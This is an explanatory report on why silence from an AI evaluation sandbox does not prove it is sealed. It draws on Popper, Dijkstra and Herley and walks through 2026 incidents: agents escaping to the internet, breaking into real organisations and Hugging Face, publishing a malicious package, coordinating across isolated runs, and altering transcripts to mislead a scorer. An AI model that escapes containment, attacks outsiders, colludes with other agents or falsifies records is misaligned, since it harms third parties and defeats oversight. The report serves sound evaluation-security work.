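# Why silence from a sandbox does not prove that it is sealed

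## What it means to call an evaluation sandbox sealed

A model evaluation tests an AI system by giving it some input and applying a scoring rule to its output. For a chatbot, this can be a question and a marked answer. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. They write files, install programs and run commands, so the evaluator has to give them a computer to work on. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets out the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success. A trial, or run, is one complete attempt at a task. Evaluators make many runs of the same task because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript is the stored record of a run, including the commands the model issued and any reasoning it wrote down. The harness is the software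 that starts the runs, supplies the tools and keeps the records.

A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts a program's or AI model's access to everything outside it. The idea is older than AI agents. The entry *Sandbox* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, goes back to a 2000 bulletin, in which an untrusted application gets only essential permissions and usually cannot use the file system or the network. The example given is a Java applet, a small program inside a web page. An agent is harder to plan for. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that evaluators can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that conflict with theirs. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) finds that people now also use the word for simulators, test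 rigs and regulators' pilot schemes. This report uses the older sense, from computer security.

The boundary matters most in tests of hacking skill. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on a machine in a made-up network, and the model must break in and retrieve it. Developers run such tests with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation named ExploitGym without its production classifiers, the programs that keep released models from pursuing high-risk hacking, according to its August 2026 technical report on its models' intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same practice. Developers do this because they have to learn what the underlying model can do before deciding which safeguards a release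 needs, and a test with the safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards.

But the practice is, as Anthropic puts it, "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". If a released model tried to attack a stranger's server, classifiers and monitoring would help stop it. In the test, the model is instructed to attack, and the only remaining safeguards are its safety training, which Anthropic left in place, and the sandbox boundary. In July 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had reached the open internet from environments that should have prevented it.

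### The parts of an evaluation environment

The innermost part is usually a container or a virtual machine. From the inside, either one looks like a separate computer. *Isolation layers*, a documentation page from the container software company Docker, explains that containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that hosts them, while a virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the shared kernel could therefore let a program escape its container. AISI offers evaluators containers to get started with and virtual machines for high-risk tests.

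A further layer of network rules determines which addresses the sandbox can reach. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the independent evaluation organisation METR, documents these rules for Hawk, the platform on which METR runs its tests. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the other containers in the same run and the lookup service that turns names into network addresses. The evaluator has to enable any further access.

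Evaluators often allow some network access because agents need software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) that models in its tests used the internet mostly to install extra software packages. Evaluators can allow this without giving the sandbox full internet access by using a package mirror or a proxy. A package mirror is an internal store that supplies public software, so the sandbox never contacts the public registry. A proxy is an intermediary that passes on requests that fit its rules and blocks the rest. OpenAI used mirrors in its research environment and, for some workloads, added a web cache through which agents could read internet pages under central controls.

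The harness runs outside the sandbox. In Hawk and in AISI's open-source framework Inspect, the model does too, and the harness sends the model's commands into the sandbox and returns the results. So the sandbox contains the agent's work but not the model, and even the strictest evaluation sandbox has one permitted connection, to the harness. METR treats the harness as trusted and gives it open internet access. The harness also holds the credentials for calling the model, which are never kept in the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a chapter of Inspect's manual, warns that the setting that cuts a container off from the network does not affect tools that run outside the container, such as web search.

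Logs, alerts and transcripts record activity but don't restrict it. Logs list events such as network requests, alerts are automatic messages sent when an event matches a suspicious pattern, and transcripts preserve what the model wrote and did. Hawk's proxy logs the requests it forwards, but METR describes this log as "best effort", meaning it can lose records, and the proxy's blocking works whether or not that happens.

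### Sealed outwards and inwards

A sandbox is sealed when what is inside can affect the outside, or receive information from it, only through routes the evaluator has expressly permitted. A route is any means by which information or effects can cross the sandbox's boundary, whether or not anybody intended it. The definition concerns what can happen, so a sandbox with an unpermitted route is not sealed even if no run has ever used that route.

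The seal protects people outside the sandbox from the model's actions. A model in a capture-the-flag challenge is doing what the evaluator asked when it scans for weak machines and breaks into them. This is harmless only because every machine it can reach was set up for the challenge.

A seal protects the test result by keeping outside information from the agent. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Its reviewers searched old transcripts for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, many of which have walkthroughs online, they found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer, and one for the earlier model o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair real faults in open-source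 software, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the repair. These numbers are small, though CAISI says its review may have missed some cases. In each instance, the score reflected a search rather than the skill that the evaluator wanted to measure.

A sealed sandbox does not guarantee a valid result, because the answer can be inside from the start. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach. A sandbox can also contain information about the outside. AISI blocked all external network access except for internal proxies to language models, and asked an agent, OpenClaw, to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. Some of this came from domain names in the network configuration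 and in security certificates. A ban on learning from the outside is therefore much stricter than a ban on internet access, and evaluators who mean only that internet access is banned should not claim the stricter ban.

In practice, an evaluator who lets an agent download things also lets it send a little information out, because fetching a page requires sending a request, and the request can carry information. By default, Hawk's proxy lets a sandbox make only the kinds of request that fetch things from a named host, with a few exceptions for copying code. METR notes that this does not limit what the address in the request can carry out, or what the host does when it receives the request.

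### What the claim has to name

"The sandbox was sealed" is incomplete without four further details, much as "waterproof" on a watch is incomplete without a depth.

The definition needs a list of permitted routes. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but its cyber evaluations allow package installation and access to certain approved websites. Either setup could be called "isolated". Evaluators also do not always know what other evaluators permit. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setup.

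The name of the software reveals little about whether a sandbox is sealed, because network access depends on the configuration. When an evaluator supplies no network settings, Inspect generates a configuration in which the container has no network. A custom configuration replaces the generated one, and unless it repeats the restriction, Docker's default applies, which allows outbound internet access. AISI explains this in the manual, but two evaluators can both truthfully report that they used Inspect with Docker even if only one of their containers could reach the internet. At OpenAI, the strictness of the rules also varied by workload within a single research environment.

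A claim that a sandbox is sealed should state the period it covers, because environments change, sometimes without any action by the evaluator. Containers start from an image, a stored copy of a system and its software, and evaluators commonly refer to an image by a label. The publisher can attach the same label to a new image, as AISI warns, so the software in a sandbox can differ from one month to the next. Someone may also discover a flaw in software that has stayed the same.

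The ability of the model inside is the least obvious of the four. Evaluators who call a sandbox "isolated" usually mean that this model, with these tools, could not get out, and that claim does not carry over to a stronger model. Ability would be irrelevant on a stricter reading, since a route out exists whether or not anyone can find it, but few evaluators mean to rule out undiscovered flaws in the container system. AISI accordingly advises using more secure sandboxes for more capable models. In Inspect's manual, it also advises against relying on a container's restricted user account to hold an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain full control of its container.

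A model's willingness to try is separate from its ability. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model studied sometimes went outside the scope of its task or broke its rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not the target. AISI saw no clear sign that more capable models did this more or less often. A weaker model may therefore try to cross the boundary as often as a stronger one but get less far.

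Singh and colleagues propose a template for claims about a system tested in a sandbox. In the template, the system has a certain property over a certain set of scenarios, with a certain uncertainty, given a particular sandbox and stated assumptions, interventions and measurement procedure. Such a finding supports a claim about deployment but does not prove it. The template works equally well for claims about the sandbox itself, where people more often leave out the assumptions.

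### Three kinds of evidence

An evaluator can support the claim that a sandbox is sealed by watching from outside, testing from inside, or inspecting the design. Silence, the absence of any sign of a crossing, means something different in each case.

Watching from outside means making ordinary runs and checking the logs, alerts, transcripts, and any complaints from people whose systems the agent might have reached. Silence means that this record contains nothing suspicious. Such records can show suspicious activity. In one AISI case, a mistake in the set-up made a cyber task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. But AISI claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without its reviewers noticing in the results it has published. It treats its counts of attempts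 as lower bounds because the automated monitor used to produce them can miss some.

In a test from inside, a person, program or model deliberately tries to escape the sandbox, and silence means that every attempt failed. Ordinary runs are very different, because an agent busy with a solvable task may never touch the boundary. AISI runs evaluations that measure how well agents can escape from sandboxes. METR states that Hawk does not yet make an automatic escape attempt before a cyber evaluation.

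METR recommends inspecting the network settings instead. Before a sensitive run, the user should generate the final settings from the task's definition and check that the lists of permitted hosts and addresses contain only what the user intended, looking in particular for the entry that opens the whole internet. An inspector can find an open route this way before any agent has used it. No agent runs during the inspection, so silence in the strict sense, meaning that no crossing is observed, is guaranteed. The comparable result is a review that finds no problem, and its value depends on how much of the system the reviewer read and understood.

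### A thousand quiet runs

Suppose an evaluator has run 1,000 cyber tasks in one sandbox. The harness built a fresh container for each run, as Inspect does, so "one sandbox" here means one design with one unchanged configuration. The evaluator permitted only the harness's own connection and access to a package mirror. No alerts went off. She searched the logs and found no traffic to unapproved addresses, noticed nothing unusual in the transcripts, and received no complaints from outside. In the methods paragraph of her report on the model, she now wants to write that "the environment was isolated".

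She can supply some of what is missing in a few minutes by adding the mirror, the configuration, the dates and the name of the model. Her sentence would then say that during those weeks, in that configuration, the model had no way of affecting or learning from the outside except through the mirror and the harness. But her only evidence is that she watched and saw no crossings, which doesn't show that no other route existed. She did not have anyone attack the boundary, and she has not read through the network settings since a colleague wrote them.

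## One leak refutes the claim, but no number of quiet runs proves it

The evaluator with 1,000 quiet runs has 1,000 true sentences of the form "in this run, nobody saw anything cross the boundary". The sentence she wants to publish has a different logical form, which is easiest to see from its opposite. Let r stand for any possible way across the boundary other than those she permitted. The claim that the sandbox leaks is then

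∃r Open(r)

or, in words, "there is at least one r that is open". Logicians call this an existential statement. "Sealed" is its negation, and the negation of an existential statement is a universal one:

¬∃r Open(r), which is equivalent to ∀r ¬Open(r)

"No route is open" means that every possible route r out of the sandbox is closed, including routes nobody has thought of. This is a stronger claim than "nobody has found an open route".

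One observation is enough to prove that a sandbox had a route out. If a server elsewhere on the internet receives a request from inside the sandbox that the evaluator did not permit, she can be sure that some route was open, even before she knows which one. Anthropic and OpenAI were in this position in July 2026. Once they knew that a model had reached the open internet, they could not claim that the environment had been sealed, however many earlier runs had been uneventful.

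A quiet run is much weaker evidence than a leak. It is one more instance of the generalisation "runs in this sandbox show no crossing", which is itself weaker than the claim that every route is closed. To generalise from 1,000 quiet runs, the evaluator has to assume that the runs she has not made would go the same way. To conclude that every route is closed, she also has to assume that if a route were open, some run would use it and somebody would notice.

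In the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, while a statement about one swan can contradict it. Similarly, nothing crosses a sealed sandbox by an unpermitted route, so a single such crossing proves that the sandbox is not sealed. The absence of crossings does not prove that it is sealed, because there would also be none in a leaking sandbox where nobody has tried the leak.

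*Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) illustrates a related distinction with thrown stones. "All thrown stones follow parabolas" covers an unlimited number of throws, while "All the throws measured so far were parabolas" covers a finite list that anyone who has it can check entry by entry. "All 1,000 runs were quiet" can be checked this way, unlike "the environment was isolated." The evaluator should add the dates and the configuration, which limit her claim of isolation in time, but the claim still covers every route.

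Popper went further and denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable. The asymmetry between refutation and proof does not depend on that view. Quiet runs can raise the probability that a sandbox is sealed, but they cannot prove it.

An evaluator can also avoid accepting a refutation. Popper concedes that one can always save a theory from an awkward observation, for instance by adding an ad hoc assumption or changing a definition. After a leak, an evaluator might likewise decide that she had permitted the route all along, or that a misconfigured sandbox was not really "the sandbox". These moves are logically possible, so Popper proposed a rule of method against them. The equivalent here is to write down the permitted routes and the configuration before the first run, so that everyone can agree afterwards on what counts as a leak. The old claim stays refuted even after the leak is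 closed, because the fix creates a new configuration. That configuration has one fewer known leak, but the evaluator knows as little as before about any others.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

Programmers know the asymmetry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

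Dijkstra presented the remark, which is usually quoted alone, as a corollary of an argument about hardware. A computer at his university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra noticed that the multiplier will perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users demand that it get every one right because they don't know in advance which ones they will need. Similarly, agents will only ever try a tiny fraction of what they could try at a sandbox's boundary, but the evaluator can't predict which fraction, so she needs every possible attempt to fail.

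"Never" is too strong for some programs. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions that Dijkstra knew about. A tester can try every input if there are few enough, limit her claim to a range of inputs that she has tested completely, or prove that all the inputs in a class behave alike and then test one from each class. These methods do not work for a whole sandbox. An agent's input is a sequence of commands with no fixed length, and the effect of a command can depend on the state of the machine at that moment, so a sandbox is harder to test than the multiplier. To sort the sequences into classes that behave alike, the evaluator would have to know how the sandbox works inside, which she cannot learn by counting quiet runs. Dijkstra concluded that people cannot convincingly demonstrate that any mechanism is correct as long as they treat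 it as a black box.

### Herley's set of secure systems

Dijkstra's tester can at least check any single multiplication. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that security claims have a further problem, because the events that would decide them have not happened yet.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, defines Y as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. He leaves "bad outcome" open and assumes only that people recognise one when it occurs. For a sandbox, we can take it to mean a crossing by an unpermitted route. A single crossing shows that the sandbox is not in Y. If none has occurred, the sandbox may be in Y, or a crossing may still happen. Waiting longer does not settle which, because the definition sets no time limit.

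Herley's first claim is the general version of this point. Observation can verify a prediction that an event will occur, but cannot falsify it unless someone specifies a time interval. His example is the prediction that somebody will guess a six-character bank password. Herley says he has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even this would not refute such a prediction. He calls a set like Y untestable, meaning that nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it.

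So far the argument concerns whether a crossing will happen, but a sandbox is sealed only if a crossing cannot happen. For this case, Herley defines a second set, K, of systems in which bad outcomes cannot occur. Every member of K is also in Y, because what cannot happen will not happen. However, a sandbox with an open route that no agent ever finds is in Y but not in K.

Some security writers treat what could happen and what does happen as the same set. Herley cites a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", under which a defender must expect intruders to use any available means. The textbook adds that attackers can and will do so. The usual justification is that many attacks on computers cost next to nothing. The principle is prudent advice for someone designing a sandbox, but it is wrong as a description of the world because many things that could happen never do.

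K is untestable too, and a time limit does not help. If someone predicts that the sandbox will not leak before Friday, people can check on Friday whether it leaked, but not whether it could have. A leak would show that it could, but no event would show that it could not.

A proof from the design can place a system in K, given assumptions about what attackers can do. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) quotes the cryptographer Krawczyk as saying that only formal models can establish the security of a design and that there cannot be empirical evidence for it. Krawczyk is right that no measurement can show that an attack is infeasible, but goes too far in ruling out empirical evidence, because failed attacks can be evidence that a design is secure without proving it.

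### Why precautions accumulate

Herley's second claim, which is less familiar and is his main conclusion, is that nobody can prove that a precaution is unnecessary for security. Suppose a colleague tells the evaluator, "This sandbox is not secure unless a person approves every package the agents download." To refute this, the evaluator would have to produce a secure sandbox without approval. She can produce one that has never leaked, but the colleague can answer that it has not leaked yet. Nobody can observe that a system belongs to Y, so nobody can produce the counterexample. The same argument applies to any precaution, however silly.

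A single leak from a sandbox refutes the claim that its measures are sufficient. A leak, or just a new idea for an attack, is a reason to add a measure, but no observation can show that an existing measure was unnecessary. Herley adds that anyone who has found a sufficient measure can also call it necessary without risk of being refuted.

His main example is password advice. He could find no organisation that backed the common rules, such as changing passwords regularly and never writing them down, with evidence of better outcomes or with testable claims. One rule is to use a different password for every account. A user who followed it for 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is comparable to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's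 Effectiveness*, Herley says it took decades to find out that much of the advice was wrong, because people had justified it in a way that cut them off from feedback.

The colleague might retreat to the claim that the sandbox is at least more secure with human approval than without it, but this is hardly easier to refute. If sandboxes with and without approval have equally clean records, the colleague can reply that lifeboats also make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored one weak point because another was easier to exploit. Some attacks are also very rare. Herley estimates that if an attack has one victim per million users a year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to show a difference.

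Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. The colleague could predict that human approvers will stop harmful packages that the automatic filter lets through, then test this by giving both the same 500 requests, some of them harmful. If the approvers catch nothing that the filter missed, the colleague no longer has that reason for the measure, although the result does not refute the bare claim that it is necessary.

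As Herley himself says, none of this shows that precautions are useless. Nor does it show that evaluators take too many. Some waste is worth tolerating in a hacking test with the usual safeguards off, because a leak would do much of its harm to strangers, while an unnecessary layer mostly burdens the evaluator. But besides wasting money, an unnecessary restriction can make a model look less capable than it is, because an agent that cannot install the software it needs will do worse at its task.

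### Proving a negative

People often sum up this kind of argument as "you can't prove a negative". Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, applies the slogan to technology in general and compares demanding proof that a technology does no harm to demanding proof that there are no black swans. In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales calls the slogan a principle of "folk logic" that skeptics and scientists concede far too readily. He maintains that one can prove a negative to the same extent as anything else.

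The slogan is false. Anyone who looks into an empty bowl can establish that there is no milk in it. If there were milk in the bowl, they would see it, and they see none. This argument has the same valid form as the refutation of a general claim by a counterexample. It works because its first premise is true. A bowl is small enough to take in with one look, and milk is visible.

Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of a bus timetable, which lists only the times when buses leave. A traveller who finds no 3:15 bus listed can conclude that there is none, assuming the list is complete. Logicians call this the closed world assumption. *Arguing from Ignorance*, a chapter on reasoning in medicine and public health, pairs it with a second condition, that somebody has searched extensively.

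A sandbox as a whole meets neither condition. The evaluator has no complete list of the places where a route might be. Watching ordinary runs doesn't reliably check even the places she knows about, because an open route looks the same as a closed one until something uses it. She therefore isn't justified in assuming that she would have seen an open route if there were one, and the conclusion about the bowl depended on that kind of assumption.

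Some parts of a sandbox, like the bowl, can be searched completely. The evaluator can read a file of network settings from start to finish. If she finds no entry that opens the whole internet, she has proved, in the ordinary sense, that the file contains none. But she has proved this only about the file, and the software that applies the settings could still have a flaw that the file doesn't show.

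Mathematicians can prove negatives about infinitely many things, so the number of possible routes out of a sandbox does not by itself rule out a proof that it is sealed. To show that there is no largest prime number, they multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one. The result has a prime factor that is not on the list, so no finite list contains all the primes. Nobody has to search through the numbers, because the argument starts from the definition of a prime and covers every case at once. A proof that a sandbox is sealed would likewise have to start from a description of the sandbox and cover every possible route, and it would hold for the real machine only as far as the machine matched that description.

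### One cable for one hour

A claim that something did not happen becomes testable when it is limited to a specific place and period. Take the claim "nothing crossed this cable between 9 and 10". If a working recorder captures every signal on the cable during that hour, then at 10 o'clock the evaluator can refute the claim if the record contains a message, or verify it if the record is empty. Specifying an interval removes the difficulty in Herley's first claim.

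But this claim leaves out most of what she wanted to know. It does not cover any other way out of the sandbox, or anything that happens after 10, when a colleague may have changed the settings. It does not even show that the cable was closed during the hour, since an idle cable may still be able to carry anything an agent sends.

In a real sandbox, some traffic has to cross the boundary, such as commands from the harness and packages from the mirror. The claim therefore has to become "nothing crossed except what the evaluator permitted". A recorder alone is not enough to check this, because somebody also has to judge whether each permitted message carried only what it was supposed to.

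The evaluator can widen the claim to cover more cables and more hours, and she can test each addition in the same way. But she can never test a claim about every route, because she can only put a recorder on the routes she knows about.

### Sampling and searching

A philosopher might object that David Hume's problem of induction applies to every general statement about the world, not just to claims about sandboxes. No engineer can deduce from past traffic that the next lorry will cross a bridge safely, yet people rightly drive over bridges. If 1,000 safe lorry crossings are good evidence about a bridge, 1,000 quiet runs should be good evidence about a sandbox.

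The objection is logically correct. The gap between the observed cases and the general claim is the same in both examples, and anyone who rejects the sandbox claim merely because the evidence falls short of proof would have to reject the claim about the bridge as well. The sandbox differs because the agent may be looking for the exception, so its past runs may not be a fair sample of its future runs. Past lorries are a fair sample of future lorries because lorries do not look for the weak point in a bridge. Thrown stones likewise do not look for the throw that would break the law of the parabola.

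An agent that searches for a way out of a sandbox can be far more likely to find one than an agent busy with something else. Suppose a route opens only after four particular actions in the right order, with 100 possible actions at each step. There are 100 million possible sequences, so an agent that isn't searching will almost never hit the right one by chance. An agent that is searching, and can tell after each step whether it has made progress, needs at most 400 tries, 100 for each step. Even if the first agent runs for a long time without a leak, the evaluator learns almost nothing about whether the second would find the route.

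Whether an agent searches for a leak can also depend on its task. Herley notes that attackers may leave a weakness alone because they have an easier way to reach the same goal. An agent that can find the flag inside the sandbox has little reason to test the boundary, but it may do so if the task is impossible, as happened at AISI after a mistake in the set-up. The next model may also be better at searching. Herley and van Oorschot remark that the atomic structure of the elements has changed less in ten million years than computer systems and their attackers have in ten. A generalisation about a sandbox therefore stops being useful much sooner than one about the elements.

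The objection is still partly right, because not every agent searches and none searches perfectly. Herley accepts that real attackers have limited knowledge and that changing methods takes effort, so he thinks probability estimates are very useful in practice. For a fixed model doing similar tasks, past runs may be a reasonable guide to the next one. And if an agent has tried hard to get out and failed, the sandbox has passed what Popper would call a severe test, which is better evidence than any number of runs in which no agent tried.

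The evaluator's 1,000 runs lack this advantage. She noticed nothing unusual in the transcripts, which is reassuring about the agents. But it also means that, as far as she knows, none of them looked for a way out, so none tested whether there was one.

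## How a leaking sandbox stays quiet

A sandbox can have an open route for months without anybody knowing. Unless somebody finds the route by reading the settings, four things have to happen before anyone learns of it: something inside the sandbox tries the route, the attempt works, an instrument such as a log or a transcript records the crossing, and a person looks at the record and recognises it as a crossing. If any of these doesn't happen, the evaluator hears nothing, just as she would if the sandbox were sealed.

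Each of the four steps depends on the one before, so an open route is no more likely to be discovered than the least likely step is to happen. Even perfect logs won't expose the route if no agent tries it or nobody reads them.

The harm to people outside the sandbox depends on where the chain breaks. If no agent tried the route, or every attempt failed, the leak has harmed nobody yet. If the chain broke later, something did cross, and a stranger may be dealing with the damage without knowing where it came from. The evaluator cannot tell which happened from silence alone.

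Across the evaluation incidents of 2026, each link in the chain broke at least once. These incidents are a biased sample because the public knows only of those where somebody eventually completed the chain, which leaves out any leak that is still quiet.

### Why most agents never try

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during capture-the-flag challenges and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers, had supplied the environments. A configuration error had left internet access open, and neither company knew. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident from January.

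In one of these challenges, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target without success for about 1,800 tool uses before it searched for anything else belonging to the company. It then found a real company with nearly the same name. If the evaluators had stopped the run after 1,500 tool uses, they would probably have recorded it as a failed attempt at a hard task, even though the route to the real company had been open the whole time.

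Two of the other models also went outside the sandbox only after the exercise had broken down. An unreleased research model worked as intended until its target machine reached a 24-hour limit and shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Claude Mythos 5 does not fit this pattern, since it reached the internet at action 30 of nearly 1,900.

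Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

Broken tasks also played a large part at OpenAI. Its models broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. During the incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an improvised message board. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also generally more likely to join when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

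Even so, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched took part in the board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. An evaluator whose tasks are all solvable and whose runs are short should therefore expect silence whether or not her sandbox leaks.

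Whether a leak shows up also depends on which model the evaluator runs. For its September assessment, Anthropic built simulated coding tasks that no agent could finish without probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. An evaluator who ran only Mythos 5.1 in a leaking sandbox would probably see no attempts, and might mistake the model's restraint for evidence that the sandbox is sealed. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the models may have noticed that the setting was artificial.

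### Attempts that fail on an open route

An agent can also try an open route and fail to get through. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI needed online files that it could not reach for its task. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded by exploiting the same kind of weakness in that service. Unless something changed between those dates, the route was already open when the first agent tried it. Somebody who saw only that attempt could have truthfully reported that an agent had attacked the boundary and that the boundary had held.

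The later agents relied partly on information that agents had exchanged on the message board. The odds of success therefore change across repeated attempts on a sandbox, because an agent that can learn from earlier failures has a better chance than the agents that failed.

OpenAI repaired the service in early July. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The failures showed that those particular requests no longer worked, but little more.

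On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The same agent later got past those controls. A reviewer who stopped at the blocked request would have taken the block as evidence that the sandbox was secure.

### Crossings that the instruments miss

A monitor can record a leak only if the leak passes the point where the monitor is installed. The evaluator with 1,000 quiet runs searched her logs for traffic to unapproved addresses, but agents at OpenAI reached the internet through an approved service. Even a complete log of the machines that a sandbox contacts directly would list that service and nothing suspicious, so her search could miss a similar leak.

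A company may also have a monitoring tool but not use it where an agent leaves the sandbox. OpenAI already used AI systems to monitor its agents' written reasoning, but mostly for internal coding work rather than research workloads. It estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had gone wrong.

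Agents sometimes falsify the record. In the Hugging Face incident, they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they researched ways to alter the transcripts. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command from the real one, though all the falsification it saw was on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but it and METR may be describing different records. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the scorer. An altered transcript may still mislead a person who later reads it to look for a crossing.

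The evaluator's last piece of evidence was that nobody outside had complained. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected anything. OpenAI (2026), however, acknowledged in its first public notice of the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, that Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion.

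Even an outsider who notices something may not be able to trace it to a sandbox. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it searched its own transcripts. A complaint reaches the evaluator only if someone outside notices the activity, works out who is responsible and gets in touch.

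### Transcripts that nobody had searched

In Anthropic's incidents, the models tried the route and got through, and the harness stored what they did. The earliest incidents in the July report date from April, but nobody recognised them for more than three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. Reviewers found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

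The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found the three incidents in six of them. Nobody has said how many of the 141,006 really had an open path, so we can't calculate how often agents use one. Dividing six by 141,006 gives about one in 23,500, but if only 6,000 runs had an open path, to take an invented figure, the rate would be one in 1,000.

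Anthropic's six runs include only those in which a model reached the internet and then broke into somebody's systems. A run in which a model fetched a web page and returned to its task would also be a crossing, but it would not be counted. Four of the six were runs of a single evaluation, whose made-up company shared its name with a real one, so the rate must depend heavily on the scenario. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is a share of all its advanced simulations, and it covers only the incidents that people have found.

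The review missed an incident because the AI agent that Anthropic used in July to search for the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task in one of the overlooked runs. That run took place in January, so about seven months passed before anyone recognised it. It brought the total to seven runs in four incidents.

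Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which is some evidence that it works. It found no others of similar or worse severity, but this is again a negative claim that depends on how well the scan and Claude's review detect a crossing.

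A leak is particularly hard to recognize in tests of hacking skill. Attacking computers is the task, so existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions, according to Irregular. A reviewer has to know which machines belong to the test to pick out the one attack aimed at someone outside it, and models often try things that the designers did not expect. There are also too many logs for people to review by hand alone.

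A delay at this link also has legal consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report a serious incident begins only when it knows about it. A developer that does not recognise a crossing in its own files therefore has no duty yet to report it.

### A false premise in the prompt

Anthropic's prompt for each of these challenges stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In fact, a route to the internet existed, but nobody had checked well enough to discover it. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for such a check before every evaluation.

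The models were told that they had no internet access, so they inferred that any website they could reach must be part of the exercise. The inference was valid, but the premise was false, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. A convincing website was not clear evidence against the premise, because designers of such exercises often include realistic details. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

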